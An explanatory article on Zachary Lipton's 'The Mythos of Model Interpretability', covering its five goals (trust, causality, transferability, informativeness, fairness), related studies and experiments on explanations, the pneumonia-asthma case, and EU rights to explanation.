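# The five goals behind demands for interpretability in Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability"

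## What Lipton argued and why people ask for interpretable models

Interpretability is the property that supposedly lets people understand a machine-learning model or its outputs. As these models spread into medicine, criminal justice and finance, more people asked for interpretability, and researchers published many methods they called interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016, last revised in 2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that the people asking for it want different things. He sorted their wishes into five goals, or "desiderata", which are trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. He also argued that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that research on it will not get far until someone distinguishes them.

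### How supervised learning keeps score

Lipton confines the argument to supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that dominated practical use when he wrote. A developer gives a learning algorithm many examples with known answers, and the algorithm produces a model that predicts the answer for new inputs. Suppose the developer has 1,000 photographs, each labeled "basketball" or "something else". The algorithm trains on 800 of them, and the developer runs the resulting model on the other 200, called the test set. If 190 predictions match the labels, the model's test accuracy is 95%. The developer then adds a rule that turns predictions into decisions. A spam filter, for example, discards any message whose predicted chance of being spam passes some threshold.

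That count depends only on the predictions and the correct answers, not on how the model arrived at its predictions. In Lipton's example of what can go wrong, basketballs happen to be the only orange objects in the collection, so the model may learn to label every orange object a basketball. It will do very well on the 200 held-back photographs, because they come from the same collection, but it will mislabel a traffic cone.

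### The objective mismatch

The usual measures of performance can be calculated from predictions and correct answers alone, yet people who could have those measures also ask for interpretability. Lipton concludes that they probably want something the measures leave out, and that we should ask them what it is. The underlying problem is an objective mismatch, a gap between what developers train and score a model on and what people need from it in use.

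Lipton argues that developers would add whatever the score leaves out if they could, and would then regard the problem as solved. His example is a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once. A firm might manage to measure productivity, but it is much less clear how anyone would write a mathematical function that measures ethics or legality. Other mismatches come from the data. For example, an online shop trains a product recommender on last year's customers, and then the products and the customers' tastes change.

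Lipton made a more modest version of the argument in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 KDnuggets post he wrote as a doctoral student. Anyone can measure the accuracy of a model that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of inputs, however opaque the model is. Yet people call some models interpretable and others not, even when they know how accurate each one is, so interpretability must be something other than accuracy. This shows only that the two words mean different things. In the later paper, Lipton goes further and treats the demand for interpretability as a sign of an unmet need.

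Researchers still make this complaint about scores. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that benchmark accuracies and win rates show what a model does but not why. They propose making interpretation part of evaluation, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

### Does the wish show that something is missing?

The weakest part of Lipton's argument is the step from people asking for interpretable models to the conclusion that the scores leave something out. People may ask for these models because they are used to them. Lipton himself writes that someone might feel more at ease with a well-understood model even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose, and he warns that a demand for transparency can be a concession to institutional bias against new methods. People who ask for familiar models want comfort,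 which accuracy does not supply, but that doesn't mean the accuracy figure describes the model badly.

There is some evidence that familiarity matters. In *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a European survey about life-threatening heart disease, patients were more willing to let a model decide whether to implant a defibrillator if they perceived the model as "personalised risk prediction" rather than "AI", though most were sceptical of letting any model decide. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* offers an explanation for such attitudes: people project their own way of thinking onto other humans, so they believe they understand a doctor's decision although they understand it no better than an algorithm's.

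However, the wish for interpretability varies in ways that habit alone would not obviously produce. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 people rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately", which is close to a direct test of Lipton's premise. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In another, participants read versions of the same application with higher or lower stakes, and rated explainability 0.85 points higher on average when the stakes were high. They had no more experience of the system in one version than in the other. This does not rule out the familiarity account, because comfort may matter more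 to people when more is at risk. A third study described systems with accuracies from 60% to 90%, and the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy.

People readily give up interpretability for accuracy, though. Nussberger and colleagues had people choose a point on a slider between a completely accurate system with no explanations and a completely explainable one with no accuracy. People leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high. The slider is a crude measure, since a system with no accuracy is useless.

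van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, offered more realistic choices. They convened two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, 36 people in all, who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. For each of four scenarios the jurors chose among three systems, and they voted as follows.

| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
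|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons are more useful for Lipton's argument than the vote totals. In the kidney scenario, one juror said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the recruitment scenario, jurors wanted explanations to help rejected applicants do better next time and to let people find and correct bias in the system. A test score does not measure whether a model serves either purpose. The contrast between medicine and the other scenarios may be somewhat exaggerated, because the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the other scenarios had recruiters and criminal-justice experts but no one affected by the decisions.

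So Lipton's inference works as a rule of thumb. A request for interpretability is a good reason to ask what the person wants to achieve, though sometimes they will have no particular goal.

### An incompletely specified problem

Soon after Lipton's paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave a similar account in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that distinguishes more clearly between needing interpretability and wanting it. They trace the need to incompleteness in how people formalise a problem, which means that something important has not been quantified. Uncertainty is different because it can be quantified, as when engineers calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. An example of incompleteness is a clinic that optimises a treatment plan for cholesterol and forgets to ask whether patients will stick to it. Another is the testing of a complex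 system, because engineers cannot list every situation in which it might fail and so cannot test them all.

Some systems therefore need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim say this is so when mistakes have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system in use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Lipton infers a gap from the demand for interpretability, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the gap and can therefore say that a particular demand reflects no gap. The jurors' votes on stroke and kidneys fit Doshi-Velez and Kim's account reasonably well, since the scenarios stipulated that the unexplained system beat human experts.

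The two accounts also agree that people turn to interpretability for things they have not yet formalised, and that formalising them would remove the demand. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once researchers wrote down formal criteria in some areas of privacy and fairness, rigorous work flourished there without interpretability. Lipton recommends richer performance measures as one way to narrow the mismatch.

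### The dilemma about the definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as being able to explain something to a person, or present it, in terms that the person can understand. They add that explanation still lacks a formal definition, and that much evaluation in the field relies on researchers knowing interpretability when they see it. Lipton argues that either everyone agrees on what interpretability means but nobody has written it down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about which models are interpretable are quasi-scientific. He favors the second view because the papers he reviewed differ in their reasons for seeking interpretability and in their methods for providing it.

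A silent consensus looks even less plausible now, because the definitions people have written down differ. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a formal definition but concedes that it is not universal. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that the field still has no agreed definition, and favours letting experts in each industry set the requirements a model must meet.

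A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), suggests a position between Lipton's two options, in which researchers disagree about exact technical definitions but nobody disputes the fuzzy notion. Many useful words have fuzzy meanings, but the survey's version of this one combines two different conditions. It calls a model interpretable if the model highlights some link between inputs and outputs, or if its way of predicting is obvious from its internal structure. A model could easily meet one condition and fail the other, so two people who both called it interpretable might be making different claims. The term is perhaps better described as ambiguous than as ill-defined. Lipton's advice that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition applies in either case.

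### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

The survey's "or" roughly matches a distinction Lipton draws between two ways of making a model interpretable. One is transparency, which means understanding how the model itself works, and it has three levels. The whole model has "simulatability" if a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters, work through every calculation and reach the prediction in reasonable time. Its parts have "decomposability" if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. "Algorithmic transparency" concerns the training procedure and means knowing, for instance, that training will settle on a single solution.

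A post-hoc explanation is information drawn from a trained model, and it need not show how the model works. It might be a written justification, a map of the pixels that most affected the output, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton points out that humans offer only this kind of explanation. Nobody can step through the calculations in a doctor's brain, and the process a doctor uses to make a decision may differ from the one used to explain it.

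Transparency and post-hoc explanation are means, though they are easily mistaken for goals. Someone who asks for a transparent model hasn't said what they need it for. A doctor who wants help with a diagnosis may get all they need from seeing three similar tumours, without learning how the model works. Lipton says a researcher can demonstrate transparency directly, but anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should state an objective and show that the explanation achieves it. Otherwise a developer may, deliberately or not, optimise for explanations that are plausible but misleading.

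### Are linear models more interpretable?

Lipton applies these distinctions to the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not, and argues that whether it is true depends on which notion of interpretability one means. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of such sums with non-linear steps in between.

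Lipton grants that linear models are more algorithmically transparent than neural networks. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, and at the time they had no comparable guarantee for modern neural networks. But simulatability depends on a model's size. Nobody can work through a linear model with a million inputs in reasonable time, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow.

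Decomposability depends on the inputs. To match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have combined and transformed until they are no longer intuitive. Even with plain inputs, the weights can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably, if frail people get vaccinated more often, a model with no information about frailty will associate vaccination with higher risk. The KDnuggets post gives the example of a diabetes model in which sugar intake may lose its weight once the inputs include blood glucose, a much better predictor.

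Lipton thinks neural networks have the advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich representations that people can visualise or put into words. He concedes that linear models have the better track record in studying the natural world, but he sees no theoretical reason why that must be so.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), by contrast, defines interpretability primarily by the form of a model, independently of the data and of any knowledge of the field. It holds that a high degree of interpretability generally separates classical models from more complex machine-learning ones. On that definition, a linear model keeps its advantage even with a million unintelligible inputs, because its form is still simple. Lipton's objections about engineered inputs and unstable weights concern the data and knowledge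 of the field, which the definition leaves out. The disagreement is mostly about what the word "interpretability" means.

### How the text changed

Not all versions of the paper list the same goals. Lipton presented it in 2016 at a workshop on human interpretability at a machine-learning conference. Two versions from June of that year list four "motives": trust, causality, transferability and informativeness. In March 2017 he added fair and ethical decision-making and renamed the list "desiderata", so the five goals appear only from that revision onwards.

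Lipton published a magazine version in the May–June 2018 issue of *acmqueue*, and *Communications of the ACM* carried the article that October. In the magazine version, he shortened the passage on fairness. The 2017 passage had discussed the right to explanation, a legal idea that people may demand reasons for automated decisions about them, and the need to be able to contest such decisions. In the magazine version, both appear only in the introduction, which names the right to explanation once and describes a rejected loan applicant who might contest a flawed premise. Contesting a decision is therefore among that version's reasons for wanting an explanation, but it isn't included under any of the five goals.

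## The five goals and how each is defined

Lipton took the five goals from other researchers' papers, where they appeared as reasons for wanting an interpretable model. He defines them briefly, mostly by example, and doesn't set tests for them. Still, the definitions usually imply what evidence would show that someone had achieved the goal.

### Trust

Many papers call interpretability a prerequisite for trust, and in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* Lipton asks what they mean by trust. It could mean confidence that a model will predict accurately, but a good enough test score justifies that confidence without interpretability. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model, which a survey can measure, though people may feel at ease with a bad model.

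Trust may also mean confidence that a model will do well on the real objectives and in real conditions. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. Someone might trust the forecasts to be accurate, but not trust the model to account for racial bias in its training data or for its own part in perpetuating a cycle of incarceration by over-policing some neighbourhoods. A test on held-back police records can't show whether the model accounts for these problems, because the records contain the same bias. Better evidence would be a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the police patrol, such as a victim survey, together with a study of what happened in the neighbourhoods after the force adopted the model.

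Lastly, trust may mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and a model each misread 10 scans out of 100. If they misread the same 10, the hospital loses no accuracy by leaving the scans to the model. If the model misreads 10 that the doctor reads correctly, the hospital has a reason to keep the doctor involved, even though the model is still 90% accurate. Evidence for this kind of trust comes from comparing human and model errors case by case.

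### Causality

Supervised learning finds associations between inputs and outcomes, but researchers often use it hoping to learn about causes. Lipton mentions simple regression models that might reveal a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. Those associations are causal, but the regression alone can't establish that, because an unobserved cause could be responsible for both variables.

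Lipton therefore states the goal modestly, as the hope that interpreting a model will give people hypotheses that scientists can test. The evidence would be that these hypotheses survive experiments, ideally more often than those the scientists would have come up with anyway. Scientists can also use statistical methods to infer causes without an experiment, but Lipton cautions that these methods rely on strong assumptions, and adds in the 2018 magazine text that practitioners don't use them widely.

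### Transferability

Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change, much as people can apply a skill in an unfamiliar situation. The obstacle to this is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers trained the model on and the data it receives in use. A test score usually shows only how well the model handles more of the same kind of data it was trained on.

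Sometimes the world changes by itself, sometimes people change the outcomes a model predicts by acting on its predictions, and sometimes people try to fool the model. Lipton cites researchers who got neural networks to misclassify images by altering them too slightly for a person to notice, even though the networks did well on ordinary held-out images.

Lipton's everyday example of manipulation is the credit score, which should be higher for people who are more likely to repay a loan. FICO computes scores with logistic regression, a type of linear model, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. The inputs include a person's debt ratio and number of accounts in good standing. Borrowers can improve the ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, and can increase the number of accounts by applying for new ones.

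Lipton's two versions differ on whether these tactics affect a person's ability to pay a debt. In the 2017 text they "do not fundamentally change" it, whereas in the 2018 text they "may fundamentally change" it. If a higher credit limit raises the score but leaves the borrower just as likely to default, the score predicts less well. But the higher score is accurate, and nobody has cheated, if the tactic makes the borrower more likely to repay. In both versions, Lipton then writes that people "game" the system and may invalidate its predictions, which fits comfortably only with the 2017 wording. The 2018 wording may be an editing slip.

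To show that a model transfers, developers would have to test it on data from another place or a later period, on data collected after people have begun acting on its predictions, or on inputs from people trying to fool it. An explanation serves this goal if it lets someone predict which of those tests the model will fail.

### Informativeness

Often a model informs a person who makes the decision. The model is scored only on its errors, but the person wants useful information. In the 2017 text, Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the answer may be right, but the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with their own.

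A diagnostic model might serve this goal by showing a doctor similar past cases. Lipton also includes projects in which researchers train a model to make predictions mainly so they can explore the structure of their data.

The natural evidence is a user study, a structured test in which people use or judge explanations. Researchers would give one group of doctors the diagnosis alone and another group the diagnosis with the similar cases, then compare the quality of their decisions. Asking the doctors whether they liked the cases would measure ease instead.

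### Fair and ethical decision-making

Courts use models to predict recidivism, the chance that someone will commit another crime, and officials use the predictions to decide whom to release or detain. Lipton asks how anyone can be sure that the predictions don't discriminate by race. Accuracy and AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, offer little assurance, so people who want fairness often ask for interpretability. Lipton remarks in a footnote that punishing people according to their predicted risk is arguably unethical in most circumstances; if so, explaining the model would not make the practice acceptable.

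Some of the evidence for fairness is statistical, such as a comparison of the model's errors across racial groups. Other evidence concerns whether a person can contest a decision. In the 2017 text, Lipton says that an explanation useful for this purpose must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offer a natural way to dispute those propositions and change the decision if they are false. He observes that little published work on interpretability addresses contestability, and that nobody knows how to prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

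### What EU law now requires

When Lipton wrote about a right to explanation, it was unclear what form the explanation should take. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since answered part of that question in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling had established that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

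The Court of Justice of the EU held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The firm must explain which personal data it used and how, in a form the customer can understand. Handing over a formula or a detailed list of every step isn't enough, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the firm from explaining. A firm that claims the material contains trade secrets must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

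These requirements come close to Lipton's conditions. The explanation must enable the customer to challenge the decision, and the words "actually applied" require it to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. The Court also suggests that it may be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. A statement such as "you would have passed with €300 more in monthly income" is falsifiable, since someone with access to the model can test it by rerunning the model. But it doesn't show whether income should count for so much.

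Selecting what to disclose is also a problem. In the slides for a December 2023 lecture, *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, Lipton and Chai point out that a model's output is all there is to say about it at one exact input. Any further information has to be about other inputs, which someone must choose. A lender could truthfully tell a customer that income affected the decision and leave out that their postcode mattered just as much.

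A newer law, the EU AI Act, adds a second right. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The trade body Leaseurope notes that these systems include credit scoring of individuals. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for this class of high-risk systems apply. It is therefore uncertain whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. The GDPR may change too. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), reported that member states had agreed a position on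 amending it but still had to negotiate the final text.

### One model and all five goals

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) later gave another reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

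The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else might need fixing, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable kind of model on data from 14,199 of the patients, of whom 10.86% had died. The model has a separate risk graph for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and it adds up the values from these graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, which means that given a random patient who died and another who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time. Logistic regression scored 0.843. The new model also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but a doctor could see the asthma graph and delete or redraw it. Other graphs showed lower risk for chronic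 lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

Some invented figures show what this means for each goal.

| Patients | Care | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 50 |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 200 |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 100 |

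Suppose a hospital gives all its asthma patients intensive care. A model trained on its records will put the risk of death at 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. Both figures are correct as long as the hospital's practice stays the same.

The model is informative because it shows that asthma patients do better than the rest. A doctor who knows about the intensive care will infer that it probably saves lives, while someone who doesn't may conclude that asthma is protective. The graph can't show which conclusion is right. This is why Lipton and Chai list theory, environment and data collection among the ingredients of an interpretation, and add "not just a model!"

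The model is badly misleading about causes. It associates asthma with half the risk, but asthma patients die at twice the rate of other patients when both receive the same ordinary care. Randomly withholding intensive care from some asthma patients would settle the matter. However, Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, so the best evidence about causes may be unobtainable here.

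Suppose the hospital uses the model for triage. The model rates asthma patients as low-risk, so they get ordinary care, and 200 per 1,000 die where the model predicted 50. Testing the model on the old records would not have revealed this error. If the developers then retrained the model on the new deaths, it would rate asthma as dangerous, and the hospital would send these patients back to intensive care. The next round of retraining could then bring back the original error.

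The hospital could reasonably have trusted the model to predict deaths under existing care, but not to decide who needed that care. It also should not have given the model control, because the doctors were already treating asthma patients correctly and the model fails on exactly those patients.

All 150 extra deaths per 1,000 are among people with asthma. Checking the old records for bias would not have revealed the danger, because the model predicted that 5% of asthma patients would die and 5% did. An explanation could have helped, because a patient who learned that the model counted asthma in favour of sending them home could dispute the claim that asthma makes pneumonia safer to treat at home, which can be tested and is false on these figures.

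### Whether the list is complete and its items separate

Lipton uses the asthma case to illustrate transferability, but it would illustrate causality equally well. The model fails at triage because it attributes the benefit of treatment to asthma, and a model of what the treatment does could have still worked after the change. The two goals are still distinct, because an online shop whose customers' tastes drift needs a model that transfers but may have no causal hypothesis to test.

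Trust is harder to separate from the other goals. In the policing example, the worries are racial bias and a model that changes its own environment, which Lipton also discusses under fairness and transferability. Confidence that a model will serve the real objectives seems to mean confidence that it meets whichever other goals matter in that case. Only the feeling of ease and the willingness to hand over control are specific to trust.

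The list also leaves out some purposes. The pneumonia researchers wanted to find errors that nobody had thought to look for, which bears on several of the goals but isn't one of them. The citizens' jurors in Manchester and Coventry wanted explanations that would help rejected job applicants do better next time. Lipton mentions a loan applicant with the same wish in the magazine introduction, but none of his five definitions covers it. He calls the paper a first step towards a comprehensive taxonomy, so these gaps are not a serious flaw.

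By 2023 Lipton had relabelled some of the goals. His lecture slides list trust, "causal / semantic explanations", "out-of-domain performance", "insight" and fairness. "Out-of-domain performance" is a clearer name than transferability for something developers can measure, but "insight" is, if anything, vaguer than informativeness. One slide near the start contains only the words "waste-basket taxon", a biologists' term for a group of organisms that fit nowhere else. Lipton presumably means that interpretable machine learning is such a category, which is a harsher criticism than the 2016 claim that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas.

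### Whether to discuss the goals directly

If people want interpretability for the sake of these goals, perhaps they should talk about the goals and drop the word. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues for something close to this in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan contends that the term lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is often a means to some further end, such as justification or non-discrimination. There may be other means to the same end, and people who describe the problem as a lack of interpretability overlook them because they have mistaken one possible solution for the problem.

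Krishnan also distinguishes explaining what caused an output from justifying it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, recounts the example of a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes their neurons firing. The description might be true, but it gives no reason to think the answer is correct. Krishnan accepts that the argument isn't decisive enough to abandon the concept of interpretability altogether. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), argues similarly that opacity in medicine matters only so far as it may stop models from generalising or clinicians from making good decisions with them. These two concerns roughly correspond to Lipton's transferability and informativeness.

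The pneumonia study is a hard case for Krishnan's view because it is difficult to discuss an end directly before anyone has thought of it. Nobody had made handling asthma correctly an objective for the model, because nobody knew there was a problem until they read the rule. Krishnan could reply that the researchers might have asked doctors beforehand which patients got special treatment, without interpreting any model. That would probably have caught asthma, but perhaps not chest pain, which the original study missed.

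Lipton partly agrees with Krishnan, since he recommends richer performance measures. One of his examples is cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some errors more than others. This would help a hospital that considers a missed death worse than an unnecessary admission. It wouldn't correct the asthma error, because the old records show low risk for asthma patients no matter how heavily the developer penalises a missed death.

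Lipton also considers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Such a system could discover how intensive care affects asthma patients, but only by denying that care to some of them. It would still need a numerical objective, and he doubts that switching to reinforcement learning will help with goals like fairness, where people struggle to define success.

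## Whether the goals conflict: formal results and experiments

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton calls people's motives for wanting interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant", but never sets out which of the five goals conflict with each other. He gives two explicit warnings near the end. One is that building transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term could delay better health care if opaque models would have predicted more accurately. The other is that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to please people may end up with misleading ones. Lipton compares this to hiring and college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" often hides racial or gender discrimination.

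Two goals conflict in principle if more of one means less of the other, however well the developers do their work. Many pairs of goals only require different evidence. The asthma graph in the pneumonia model showed which patients died, and learning why would have taken an experiment, but the experiment wouldn't have made the graph less informative. A goal can also conflict with one particular means of reaching another goal, and developers can avoid that conflict by choosing a different means. Lipton's two warnings are about transparent models as a means of winning trust and pleasing explanations as a means of winning acceptance.

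### Simple models and fairness

Developers often simplify a model to make it interpretable. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, this reduces fairness.

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, a college, for example, chooses among applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. An applicant's features, such as grades and an essay, fully determine how good the applicant is, regardless of group. Good features are rarer in the disadvantaged group. Specifically, whenever one set of features is better than another, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is higher among those with the better set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that no two averages coincide by accident.

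A simple rule sorts applicants into cells using only some of their features, then scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average quality. At least one cell must contain applicants of different quality. A short checklist or a small decision tree works this way. The college admits applicants from the highest-scoring cell first and works down. Efficiency is the average quality of the admitted applicants, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

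Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple admission rule, there is a more complicated rule that is at least as efficient and equitable for any number of places, and more efficient and more equitable for some number. They also prove that if a rule ignores group membership but groups together applicants of different quality, the college can make it more efficient by taking group membership into account, but this makes it less equitable.

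Their worked example shows how this happens once it has numbers. Say each group has 1,000 applicants, and an applicant is good only if both grades and essay are strong. In the advantaged group 90% have strong grades and 80% have strong essays, independently of each other. In the disadvantaged group the figures are 10% and 20%. That makes 720 good applicants in one group and 20 in the other. The college has 100 places and picks at random among applicants it ranks equally, which gives these averages:

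| Rule | Good applicants admitted | Disadvantaged applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 74 | 10 |
| Grades only, after first admitting disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and essays | 79 | 27 |
| Grades and group, no essays | 80 | 0 |
| Grades and essays, ignoring group | 100 | 3 |

The second rule beats the first on both counts because it finds the 20 disadvantaged applicants whose essays the simple rule ignored. The third rule shows how simplicity gives a college a reason to use group membership, which it wouldn't have if it read every essay. Among applicants with strong grades, 80% of the advantaged have strong essays and only 20% of the disadvantaged do, so a college that doesn't read essays can use group membership to guess who has a strong one.

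In the last row, the most efficient rule admits only three disadvantaged applicants, fewer than the simple rule, so a more complicated model is not necessarily fairer. The theorem guarantees that some complicated rule beats the simple one on both measures, but in this example the rule that does so treats the two groups differently, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the group might be applicants from a poor region, whom colleges often favour openly, and that lawmakers should know what would be lost under a ban.

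They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after localities adopted these laws. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records used race to guess at them, much as the college in the third row uses group membership to guess at essays.

The result is narrower than the title suggests, because equity here means only the share of places a group receives. It doesn't cover whether a rejected applicant can understand and contest the decision, which a checklist may well make easier. The theorem also doesn't apply to post-hoc explanations, because they leave the model as complicated as it was. But a developer who simplifies a model to win trust may well make it less fair.

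### Visible models and catching mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple, visible models help their users. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a linear model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. All versions made the same predictions in almost every case, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

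The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in their model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though people on average made the estimates worse by adjusting them.

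The researchers then checked whether people would notice a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, found the same result. A third, in which 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model's, did not. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the weights again corrected the error less, but the difference disappeared when a message warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment itself.

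However, the researchers had invented that apartment after noticing the huge bonus for bathrooms in the model's weights. Seeing the weights helped people find the model's weakness when they were studying it, but hindered them when they were using it to price one apartment. The researchers who spotted the asthma rule were also studying a model rather than using it to treat a patient. This suggests that a transparent model can be good for auditing and bad for daily use. It isn't a conflict in principle, since a warning message removed the harm.

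### Explanations and wrong advice

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations make people more accurate. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people, and better alone than with their help, so anything that made people defer to it looked like an improvement. In one such study, people alone spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%.

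Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was scored 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer brought no further gain (88%), and explanations didn't significantly help on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice. This raised their accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

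Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 points better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people found those reviews easy, so Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried giving the argument for the AI's second choice whenever it was unsure. People then agreed less with its unsure advice, but their final accuracy didn't improve. They liked this approach, at least when a person had written the explanations. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that evaluated explanations by surveying its doctors could easily conclude that they worked, even if they hadn't made the doctors more accurate.

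### Trust in a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested Lipton's second warning most directly, in *How do I fool you?*. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it in bail decisions. The model used race and gender, and 9.1% of the students who saw the model itself trusted it. Among those who saw only an explanation that left out race and gender, 70% trusted the model. This rose to 88% when the explanation also mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates, which students had said a model should consider. When an explanation included race and gender along with these factors, only 10% trusted the model.

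Every explanation agreed with at least 97% of the model's decisions. An explanation can therefore match nearly all of a model's decisions and still be wrong about which inputs the model used, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is hard to attribute to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students explore several explanations for themselves, and only one trusted the model.

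Trust and fairness conflict here if trust means a feeling of ease, because a misleading explanation produces that feeling by hiding the unfairness. If trust means well-founded confidence that the model will serve the real objectives, the students who saw race and gender in the model were right not to trust it, and the two goals don't conflict.

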